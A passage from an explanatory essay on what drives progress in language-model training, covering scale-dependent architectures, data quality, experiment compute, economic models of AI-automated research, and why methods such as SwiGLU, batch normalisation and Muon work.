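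The total is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude, from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The team recalculated it with the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 if the curves still had to match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million if they didn't, although curves that miss the measured losses aren't very believable. Published evidence on the exponents is also mixed. A 2021 study of speech also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, but a 2022 study of translation found little difference between transformers and a design that combined the two.

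The comparison may be unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and never made a similar effort for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But their passages were only 128 tokens long, and transformers have their largest advantage on longer ones. The figure of 352 also measures the gain over an LSTM design available in 2012. Newer recurrent networks now compete with transformers at moderate scale, so developers would have lost less than that if they had never found the transformer and had used the next best design instead.

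Coming within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 estimate also doesn't confirm much, because Whitfill's critique suggests that 22,000 may be far too high. The evidence for scale dependence is the widening gap within the tested range, which needs no extrapolation.

The list of large ideas may be too short. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two later studies in which its advantage grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Although these estimates differ widely, mixture-of-experts is a third scale-dependent improvement if either study is right about the trend.

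### What happens to claimed improvements

Researchers have published hundreds of improvements to language models since 2017, many with impressive results. If most of them worked as well as reported, the gains from the small ideas should add up to far more than 2.6. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that papers proposing an improvement report larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others.

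In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues at Google rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one program. They trained each version, with about 223 million parameters, on the same text and tested it on language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly minor adjustments, such as a different function inside each layer, or changes that added parameters or made the model slower. Several of the other helpful changes had been developed in the same software the team was using, which suggests their success depended on details of the code.

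Fedus and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the team's code. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct. The main weakness of the test is that the team deliberately kept the training settings fixed, so a design that needed different settings was unlikely to perform as well as it could.

Developers of new optimisers have often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately before comparing them. They found that changing only the learning rate in the widely copied GPT-3 recipe could double AdamW's training speed on a model with 100 million parameters. Many of the claimed twofold gains therefore came from comparing new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW.

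Wen and colleagues found that no alternative was more than 1.4 times faster than a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon, adjust a whole matrix of parameters together instead of one parameter at a time. Their advantage shrank from about 1.3 or 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, so the benefit of a new idea can evidently shrink with scale as well as grow. These speedups were measured in training tokens, and a matrix-based optimiser can take up to 10% more arithmetic per step, which would use up most of a 1.1-fold saving. Still, the Chinese company Moonshot used a variant of Muon for its very large model Kimi K2, so at least one developer with a lot of money at stake thought it worthwhile.

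Neither study rules out many small ideas adding up, and some ideas matter in ways a compute-equivalent gain can't capture. For example, the original transformer needed so much memory for very long passages that developers could run it on them only by leaving most of each chip idle. Byrnes describes a series of changes to attention, starting in 2019, that fixed this. He thinks they were very important but says he can't quantify their effect. Tests on short passages with small models wouldn't detect it at all.

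### The case for better data

The Freethink essay *There are no new ideas in AI* argues that only the datasets are new, and matches each of four breakthroughs with a source of data. Deep neural networks made it possible to learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Transformers made it possible to learn from the text of the web, RLHF from people's judgements of good writing, and reasoning models from programs that check answers. The underlying mathematics existed by the 1990s. The essay argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers would have found something else that could learn from the web.

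The essay's best evidence is an attempt to match BERT, an early transformer from Google, with a state-space model. After about a year and hundreds of adjustments, the state-space model did about as well on the same data. The essay concludes that a dataset limits what any model can learn from it, but two designs can perform equally well without either being near a limit. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers learned much more than LSTMs from the same text.

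The order of events is also a problem for the essay. The web was enormous well before 2017, and programs that check code are older than the web, but developers only later found ways to train models with them. R1-Zero didn't even need written solutions. The essay shows that each breakthrough needed data, but not that it could have happened without a new idea.

A stronger, more modest version of the argument is that most of the improvement since the transformer has come from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by taking one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and training models on the combinations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest dataset was an imitation of GPT-2's, with about 9 billion tokens, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which uses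 a trained classifier to pick out web pages likely to improve a model. They scored each model by its average on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total of the two. But moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate estimates. Separate estimates also overstated the combined gain in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues.

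This result conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that two ideas explain nearly everything, because Patel and Han's experiment excludes the gains from both. Its oldest recipe is already a transformer, so it doesn't measure the switch from the LSTM. Patel and Han also chose the best balance of model size and amount of training text for every combination, which removes the effect of the Chinchilla correction. They divided up the remaining gains, where Gundlach and colleagues had found little for new algorithms to explain.

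The size of the data gain depends heavily on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that adds scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions to web text, scored worse than models trained on the 2019 collection, probably because the tests consist of general questions in English prose. A programming test might have reversed the order. Some of the apparent gain from better data therefore comes from training on text that more closely resembles the test.

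The value of filtering data may also depend on scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. A large one can absorb more of it, and strict filtering leaves so little text that a large model has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study which claims that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter. If so, small experiments exaggerate how much careful selection helps frontier models. Patel and Han raise the same doubt about their own small runs. They think better recipes helped mainly by stopping very large training runs from breaking down, which their runs couldn't measure.

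Their experiment also leaves out data that people or models produce specially for training. Byrnes notes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on material from human experts, which they probably wouldn't do if it didn't help. He also thinks distillation is the main reason a model of a given quality has become so much cheaper to run. Each new frontier model can produce better training text for small models, so the small ones keep improving. Some of the gain from this text therefore comes from the larger model's compute.

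### Six hundred times cheaper than GPT-2

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 is a well-documented example for comparing these explanations. Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, a small public program for training a language model. In a January 2026 note that Willison (2026) reproduces, he calculated that OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 in 168 hours on 32 of Google's chips, for about $43,000. A model trained with nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years.

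Karpathy, in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data without dividing the saving between them. Byrnes offers a division:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Faster code for the same arithmetic | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The factors multiply to exactly 600 because Byrnes chose them to fit. He took the hardware figure from the trend in chip prices and guessed the rest, and he says he didn't check the details.

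A rough calculation supports part of this. Eight H100s can do about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in three hours at their full rated speed. GPT-2's training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by outside estimates, so nanochat needed at most about a forty-fifth as many operations. Cheaper chips and faster code can't reduce the number of operations, so algorithms and data together must account for a factor of at least about 45, close to the 40 in the table.

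The split of that factor between the two is less certain. Patel and Han's experiment covers nearly the same years and also starts from GPT-2. Its separate gains were 12 for data and 3.7 for recipes, so data contributed more, as in Byrnes's split of 8 and 5. But its combined gain was only 15, well short of 45. Nanochat uses newer methods, including Muon, and the two projects used different tests. Changing the dataset still brought a quick gain in 2026, cutting nanochat's training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

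All of these comparisons are about reproducing GPT-2, an old and very weak model. It was trained without the data work of the following years, and the saving at the frontier may be much larger or smaller than 600-fold.

### Is finding better data an idea?

Better data can come from spending or from ideas. When a company pays doctors and mathematicians to write worked answers, it is mostly buying labour, and a competitor who wants the same material has to pay for it again. Downloading more of the web is also closer to spending. But a method for choosing pages is closer to an idea, because once one group has found that a classifier can pick out useful text, others can copy the method for almost nothing, just as they can copy a better optimiser.

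Most of these methods needed no new concept. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many data improvements seem like things one could find by training models on different selections of text and keeping whichever selection produces the best scores. This fits the claim that progress took many fairly easy ideas better than the claim that it took none, since somebody still had to think of what to try.

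To train GPT-2, OpenAI needed a large collection of readable web pages but couldn't afford to judge millions of them. It used pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up, so thousands of people had already done the sorting for free. This method had nothing to do with neural networks and cost very little, and outsiders who read about it built their own version of the dataset.

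## Does finding new ideas itself depend on compute?

OpenAI needed very little compute to choose web pages by Reddit votes, but researchers have to test most ideas about training, which takes compute. If an idea helps only large models, small tests won't reveal its value. A company with more compute would then also find more ideas, so compute and ideas would not be independent causes of progress.

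Suppose, with invented starting figures, that a new design needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁷ FLOP, so its compute-equivalent gain there is 0.5, and that the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, as the transformer's gain over the LSTM roughly does. At 10²¹ FLOP the new design has a gain of 5, but a researcher with only 10¹⁷ FLOP would reasonably discard it. The two designs are level at 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Above that the new design is better, but a badly tuned baseline can distort a comparison by a factor of two, so the advantage would be hard to see until the gain reaches 2, at about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 256 times the compute the researcher has.

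Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Anson Ho's post for Epoch AI. Ho adds that human feedback and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

More compute can also make up for a lack of skill. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026 and somebody then built a very poor one. It might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the improvement over the LSTM would still be obvious.

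### Advances that need scale and advances that don't

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguished compute-independent advances, which give similar gains at small and large scales, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt at small scale but give larger gains with more compute. They estimated gains from published results, then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters to test some of the advances directly.

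| Advance | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position markers | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
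| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | Independent | none given | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values. Sharing them saves memory and made one part of a translation model 12 times faster at generating text. A measure of training efficiency doesn't include this benefit.

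The largest estimates are the least reliable. The figures of 20 and 50 for the transformer compare it with ensembles of rival models in the 2017 translation tests. Compared with a single ConvS2S model in the same tests, the transformer used about 3 and 6.5 times less compute, and it also scored higher. The figure of 11 for mixture-of-experts is the ratio of the GPU-hours used for Llama 3.1 405B to those used for DeepSeek-V3, so it also reflects every other difference between those models.

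The experiments fit the two classes only partly. Both compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, but neither reached a gain of 1. Sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline at 110 million parameters, which should mean a gain above 1, so either the reported loss or the reported gain is probably wrong. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results show that a small test can substantially understate or overstate a method's gain in a larger model.

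Josephson (2025), a member of the team, went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, estimating that perhaps 99% of past gains came from compute-dependent advances, though he gave no calculation. He also noted that nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives. This agrees with the importance Gundlach and colleagues gave to a few scale-dependent changes, but so few examples give little basis for predicting whether future advances will also depend on compute.

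### How much compute goes into experiments

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses a small part of the compute that goes into developing it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the other uses: testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic training text, and training models that companies never release.

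OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI compared reports of OpenAI's total compute spending with the likely cost of those runs. Denain and Wu found similar proportions at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI). The remaining 90% is an upper limit on the cost of looking for ideas, because it includes generating training text, which is partly production.

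These figures change the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because the estimate that GPT-5 took less training compute covers only the final runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI may have used some of that extra compute to work out how to make do with a smaller final run.

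Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they copy their rivals. Knowing that a method works for another company evidently doesn't tell them everything they need to make it work in their own models.

### Could more researchers replace the experiments?

If a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, they could think harder about which experiments to run. They would still have to share the same computers. Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. The standard formula for the resulting research effort is:

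F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of research labour, and γ sets how much weight compute gets. The following figures are for γ = 0.5 and show what happens to research effort when only labour grows:

| Increase in labour | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 1 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

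If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is below 1, the two are complements, and fixed compute caps research effort however many researchers there are. The cap disappears if σ is above 1, because labour can then substitute for compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected headcounts, wages and chip rental prices, and looked at how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to labor. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

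But experiments near the frontier became more expensive as frontier models grew, even though the price of compute fell relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaced a company's compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could afford. Using the same data, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

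Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, which moves it from substitutes to slight complements, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. In Epoch AI's later split, experiments use nine times as much compute as final runs. The two figures may define training differently, and a constant error in the ratio would not matter. But if the ratio changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

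The main reply is that researchers don't need frontier-sized experiments because they can extrapolate from smaller ones. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, argues this and observes that researchers kept finding better methods even as the number of frontier-sized runs in the world fell. Josephson answers that the experiments a leading laboratory considers small are now much bigger. A test on hundreds of H100 chips is small compared with training GPT-4 but far beyond what most outsiders can afford.

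Under Whitfill and Wu's model, the reply would require researchers to learn from ever smaller runs. If a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run is informative enough, a company gets a thousand times as many useful experiments from its chips. That benefit is large but comes only once, because adding researchers still won't add experiments. If an AI system could learn as much from a run a ten-thousandth the size of a frontier run as people learn from one a thousandth the size, the same chips would allow ten times as many useful experiments.

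Another reply is that the ideas found so far may depend on scale because developers were scaling up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that researchers with growing budgets have little reason to look for methods that work best on small ones. With fixed compute, people or AI systems might look for different ideas and find them, as academic labs already do to some extent. Ho is more doubtful, because he would expect someone to have found large gains at fixed compute already if they were easy to find. But he accepts that fixed compute may be less of a limit on improving training data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

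Better evidence should be possible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to its teams, then compare their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### AI systems as researchers

The question became more pressing in 2026 because AI systems began to contribute noticeably to AI research. Running them takes compute, so a company can now add research labour by buying chips as well as by hiring people.

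Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell AI models. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published mixed test results for their models. The models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. Optimisation suits AI unusually well because a program can measure success exactly.

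Judging what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with its researchers' and reported that Claude Mythos Preview's beat the researchers' 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI thinks the work is worth the compute, but it is little evidence of how many new ideas the work produced.

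Other studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite have mixed results. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's ideas. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out, though four attempts are too few to show how often such systems fail.

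Cunningham and colleagues summarise work in which METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, gave agents the more limited task of speeding up the training of a small language model. Contributors to the same public project estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements at lower cost, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, even as they used more compute to keep searching. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run, so exactly where they stalled is uncertain.

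### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

If AI systems improve the methods used to train their successors, each generation could speed up the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more staff or training compute. They multiply three numbers and check whether the product exceeds 1.

The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both triple each year, so this is 1. The second is the increase in research productivity from a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index. The third is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5. The product of the three exceeds 1 if each point raises research productivity by more than about 15%, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

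The actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when its benefit was unclear and may have been zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives an estimated compound gain of about 9% per point, well below the threshold. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even the top of that range is only about 4% per point.

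The threshold is much less certain than it looks in this comparison. If better methods cut the required compute 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The true return to research is also lower if much of the measured efficiency gain came from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per point to be rising, so the current value may be higher than an average since early 2025.

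Compute could still limit progress even if AI systems could do every researcher's job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human research labour, but by design it leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include such shortages in their model, but lack the measurements to estimate their effect.

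### What the search costs

Studies that divide the credit for progress usually count only the compute in the final training run and attribute the rest of the improvement to methods. If OpenAI's 2024 split is typical, they leave out about nine tenths of the compute used in development. Some of the progress they credit to ideas therefore came from the compute used to find and test those ideas. Compute does not deserve all of that credit, because somebody still had to propose the ideas, but it is a mistake to treat them as an alternative to spending on compute.

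The effects of researchers and compute on the discovery of new methods are hard to separate historically because both grew at the same time. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that each year the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold, the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, and methods improved perhaps threefold. Nobody has observed a frontier laboratory keep its researchers but lose its growth in compute. The nearest case is DeepSeek, which trained a competitive model under export controls with about a tenth of the GPU-hours Meta had used, but it still had thousands of advanced chips and could learn from others' published work.

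Forethought argues that dependence on scale makes future progress harder to predict. Methods would have improved more slowly in the past if compute had stayed fixed, which suggests that progress would be slow if compute were frozen in the future. But if compute were frozen at a much higher level than today's, researchers could explore many methods that are useless at today's scale, and there might be more or fewer of these than in the past.

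More compute has never guaranteed new ideas. Google had more chips than OpenAI in 2020 but didn't build GPT-3, and METR's agents stopped finding improvements before they had spent their budget. Extra compute makes a good idea easier to recognise once somebody tries it, and AI systems can now try many more ideas. How much more this helps depends on whether they get better at choosing what to try, the part of research where the evidence is weakest.

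## Do researchers know why their improvements work?

Knowing why earlier methods worked helps researchers choose what to try next. But many of the improvements in current models caught on before anyone knew why they worked. Some inventors offered no explanation, and others offered one that later experiments contradicted. In a few cases, the theory came before the method.

### SwiGLU

Each block of a transformer has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. In the 2017 design, the feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets any negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU changes the first half. It computes two lists of numbers from the same vector and multiplies them entry by entry, so one list acts as a gate on the other:

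output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Here x is the token's vector, W, V and W₂ are matrices of learned parameters, and ⊗ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried five gates of this kind. Gated layers already existed, since Dauphin and colleagues had introduced them in 2016, so they were a reasonable thing to test. A gated layer needs three matrices instead of two, and he made them smaller to keep the parameters and compute equal. These are some of the losses on a task of filling in missing text:

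| Feed-forward layer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.677 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 |
| Gate, no curve | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |

Most of SwiGLU's gain came from the multiplication. A gate with no activation function gave about 70% of the improvement, while the new activation function alone gave none. Shazeer trained each version to the end only once, but in repeated shorter runs SwiGLU's advantage was several times larger than the variation between runs. When Narang and colleagues retested dozens of changes, SwiGLU was one of the few that helped, lowering the loss from 1.865 to 1.806.

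SwiGLU is now standard in open models, but when Shazeer introduced it, he offered no explanation for why it worked and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". Yudkowsky and Soares cite this remark in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* as evidence that people who improve network designs often can't say why the improvements work. One joke can't show how often that happens, but Shazeer didn't lack an explanation because he was inexperienced, since he had helped invent the transformer.

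Six years later, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They argue that the gate makes training examples interfere less with one another. If two examples push the parameters in nearly the same direction, the network is slow to learn the difference between them. The gate multiplies the overlap between their directions by the similarity of the inputs, which is close to zero for two unrelated inputs with many entries.

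They measure the gate's effect with the condition number, κ, which compares the pattern the network learns fastest with the one it learns slowest. In their setting, each training step removes at least 1/κ of the remaining training loss. If κ is 100, a tenfold reduction takes at most 230 steps, and if κ is 10, it takes at most 22. In their analysis, the gate lowers κ roughly in proportion to the number of entries in the input. In experiments on several networks, including GPT-2, gated versions trained faster, but at the same training loss, the gap between their performance on training data and on new data was about the same as for ungated versions.

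The mathematics covers a network with two layers, random inputs and internal features that barely change during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that keeping the features nearly fixed leaves out the learning of new ones, which real networks depend on. The explanation is plausible for a large language model, but nobody has derived it for one.

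### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, designed in 2015 for image recognition, did come with a reason. Transformers use a close relative called layer normalisation. During training, the network processes examples in small batches. For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. If a unit's values for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, subtracting and dividing turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

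*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reported that its method let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which keep changing as those layers learn. They called this change internal covariate shift and expected training to go faster if the mean and spread of each layer's inputs stayed fixed.

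Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this by putting the instability back. They trained an image network with batch normalisation and then added random noise after each normalisation step, with a mean and spread that changed at every training step. The inputs to each layer became less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the plain one. (The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all.)

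Stable inputs therefore can't be the main reason for the benefit, at least in the networks they tried. Santurkar and colleagues proposed that normalisation smooths the loss landscape, the surface that shows how the loss changes with the parameters. On a smooth surface, the direction that reduces the loss now is still a good direction after a large step, so training can use larger steps. A year later *PyHessian* (2019), which measured the curvature of the surface more directly, reported that this claim "is not correct in general".

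Many researchers still thought that deep networks needed some kind of normalisation. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaced each normalisation layer with a fixed S-shaped curve that limits extreme values:

DyT(x) = γ × tanh(αx) + β

Here α, γ and β are learned, and the formula uses no mean or standard deviation. Its inventors chose it because normalisation layers in trained networks tend to produce a similar curve. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes a large search for a better curve. The best curve found beat standard normalisation on images, speech and DNA sequences, and its advantage seemed to come from doing better on new data rather than fitting the training data more closely. Ioffe and Szegedy had mainly expected normalisation to speed up training, so after ten years of use researchers had still not settled what it contributes.

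### Step-by-step prompting

In 2022 researchers found that a language model solves many more problems when prompted to write out its reasoning first. A group at Google did this by putting worked solutions in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues then found that a GPT-3 model's score on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7% when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. They had compared several wordings and had no theory to predict which would do best.

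Researchers have a good explanation for why writing out the steps can help. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes an intermediate result, it can read that result back through attention and continue from there. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can write 340 (17 × 20) and 68 (17 × 4), and then it only has to add them.

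This doesn't explain why a model trained to continue web pages would use the extra tokens well, or why one phrase works better than another with nearly the same meaning. But developers built on the discovery without those answers. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 depend on long written reasoning, which reinforcement learning made much more effective.

### Choosing a learning rate from theory

Maximal update parametrisation is the clearest case of theory leading practice. It deals with the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. A rate that is too high can ruin a training run, and one that is too low wastes compute. Developers can test many rates on a small model but not on a very large one. The best rate also usually changes as the network gets wider (has more units in each layer).

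Part of the reason is that a unit adds up its weighted inputs. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, each of size 1, and a training step moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output. The output rises by 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same step raises it by 10, so the layer's learning rate has to be ten times smaller to have the same effect.

Greg Yang and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for the learning rates and starting weights throughout a network. As Simon and colleagues explain, Yang's group asked what happens as the network's width approaches infinity. Some rules make the numbers in the network grow without limit, and others prevent it from learning anything. Under all the remaining rules, the network's internal features either stay frozen at their starting values or keep changing during training. Yang's group chose the rules that let the features change, because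 a useful network has to learn features.

The theory predicts that, under the new rules, the best learning rate should hardly change with width. In 2022 experiments on transformers, the best rate stayed nearly constant under those rules but fell as width increased under the usual ones. The researchers also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 version of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining.

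The method makes tuning cheaper and safer, so it would probably show little gain over a large model that was already perfectly tuned. The explanation for why it works is also incomplete, because it describes infinitely wide networks, and real ones are far narrower relative to the amount of training data than the theory assumes. Simon and colleagues note that the method is useful only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows, which the original theory doesn't establish. Later studies have found a few network properties that do stabilise quickly and seem to determine the best settings.

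### Muon

Muon, the optimiser that adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together, has a more mixed history. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024. An ordinary update to a matrix tends to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three directions would all become about 1. The hope is that the weak directions contain useful information that an ordinary update almost ignores.

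There is also a mathematical argument for Muon. For a small step with a fixed limit on how much it can change a layer's output, Muon's rule reduces the loss fastest. But its developers refined it while competing to train a small copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, so trial and error played a large part.

The argument didn't predict how large the benefit would be. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of such optimisers over a well-tuned AdamW shrank as models grew, to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Simon and colleagues count Muon among the optimisers that theory motivated, but they also say it is an open problem why methods such as Adam and Muon train large language models better than simpler ones do. Theory can evidently lead researchers to a useful method without explaining why it works.

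### Forecasts without an agreed explanation

Scaling laws fall between these cases. Kaplan and colleagues found their formula by fitting curves to experiments, and it forecast GPT-3's loss well. Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody knows why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Proposed explanations include the number of dimensions in which the data vary, the way networks pack many features into limited space, and power laws in the tasks themselves. The design of the network and the optimiser may also matter. The recent attempt to derive the laws from the statistics of language is a step forward, but no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings before anyone trains a model.

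Simon and colleagues compare these formulas to the laws of Kepler and Ohm, which scientists found in measurements and explained later. Scaling laws are real knowledge, as Kepler's laws were, but without an explanation, a fitted formula gives little guidance about where it will stop working. Developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size for two years before the Chinchilla paper corrected it.

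### The alchemy dispute

Researchers argued openly about this lack of explanation in December 2017, a few months after the transformer paper appeared. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a ten-year-old paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). One of his examples was batch normalisation, a widely used technique that researchers could not explain.

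Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple problems and won't take on a complicated one until it has practical importance. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, and blamed this kind of attitude for leading the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. The field had dropped them, even though they worked, because they had no mathematical guarantee of finding a good solution.

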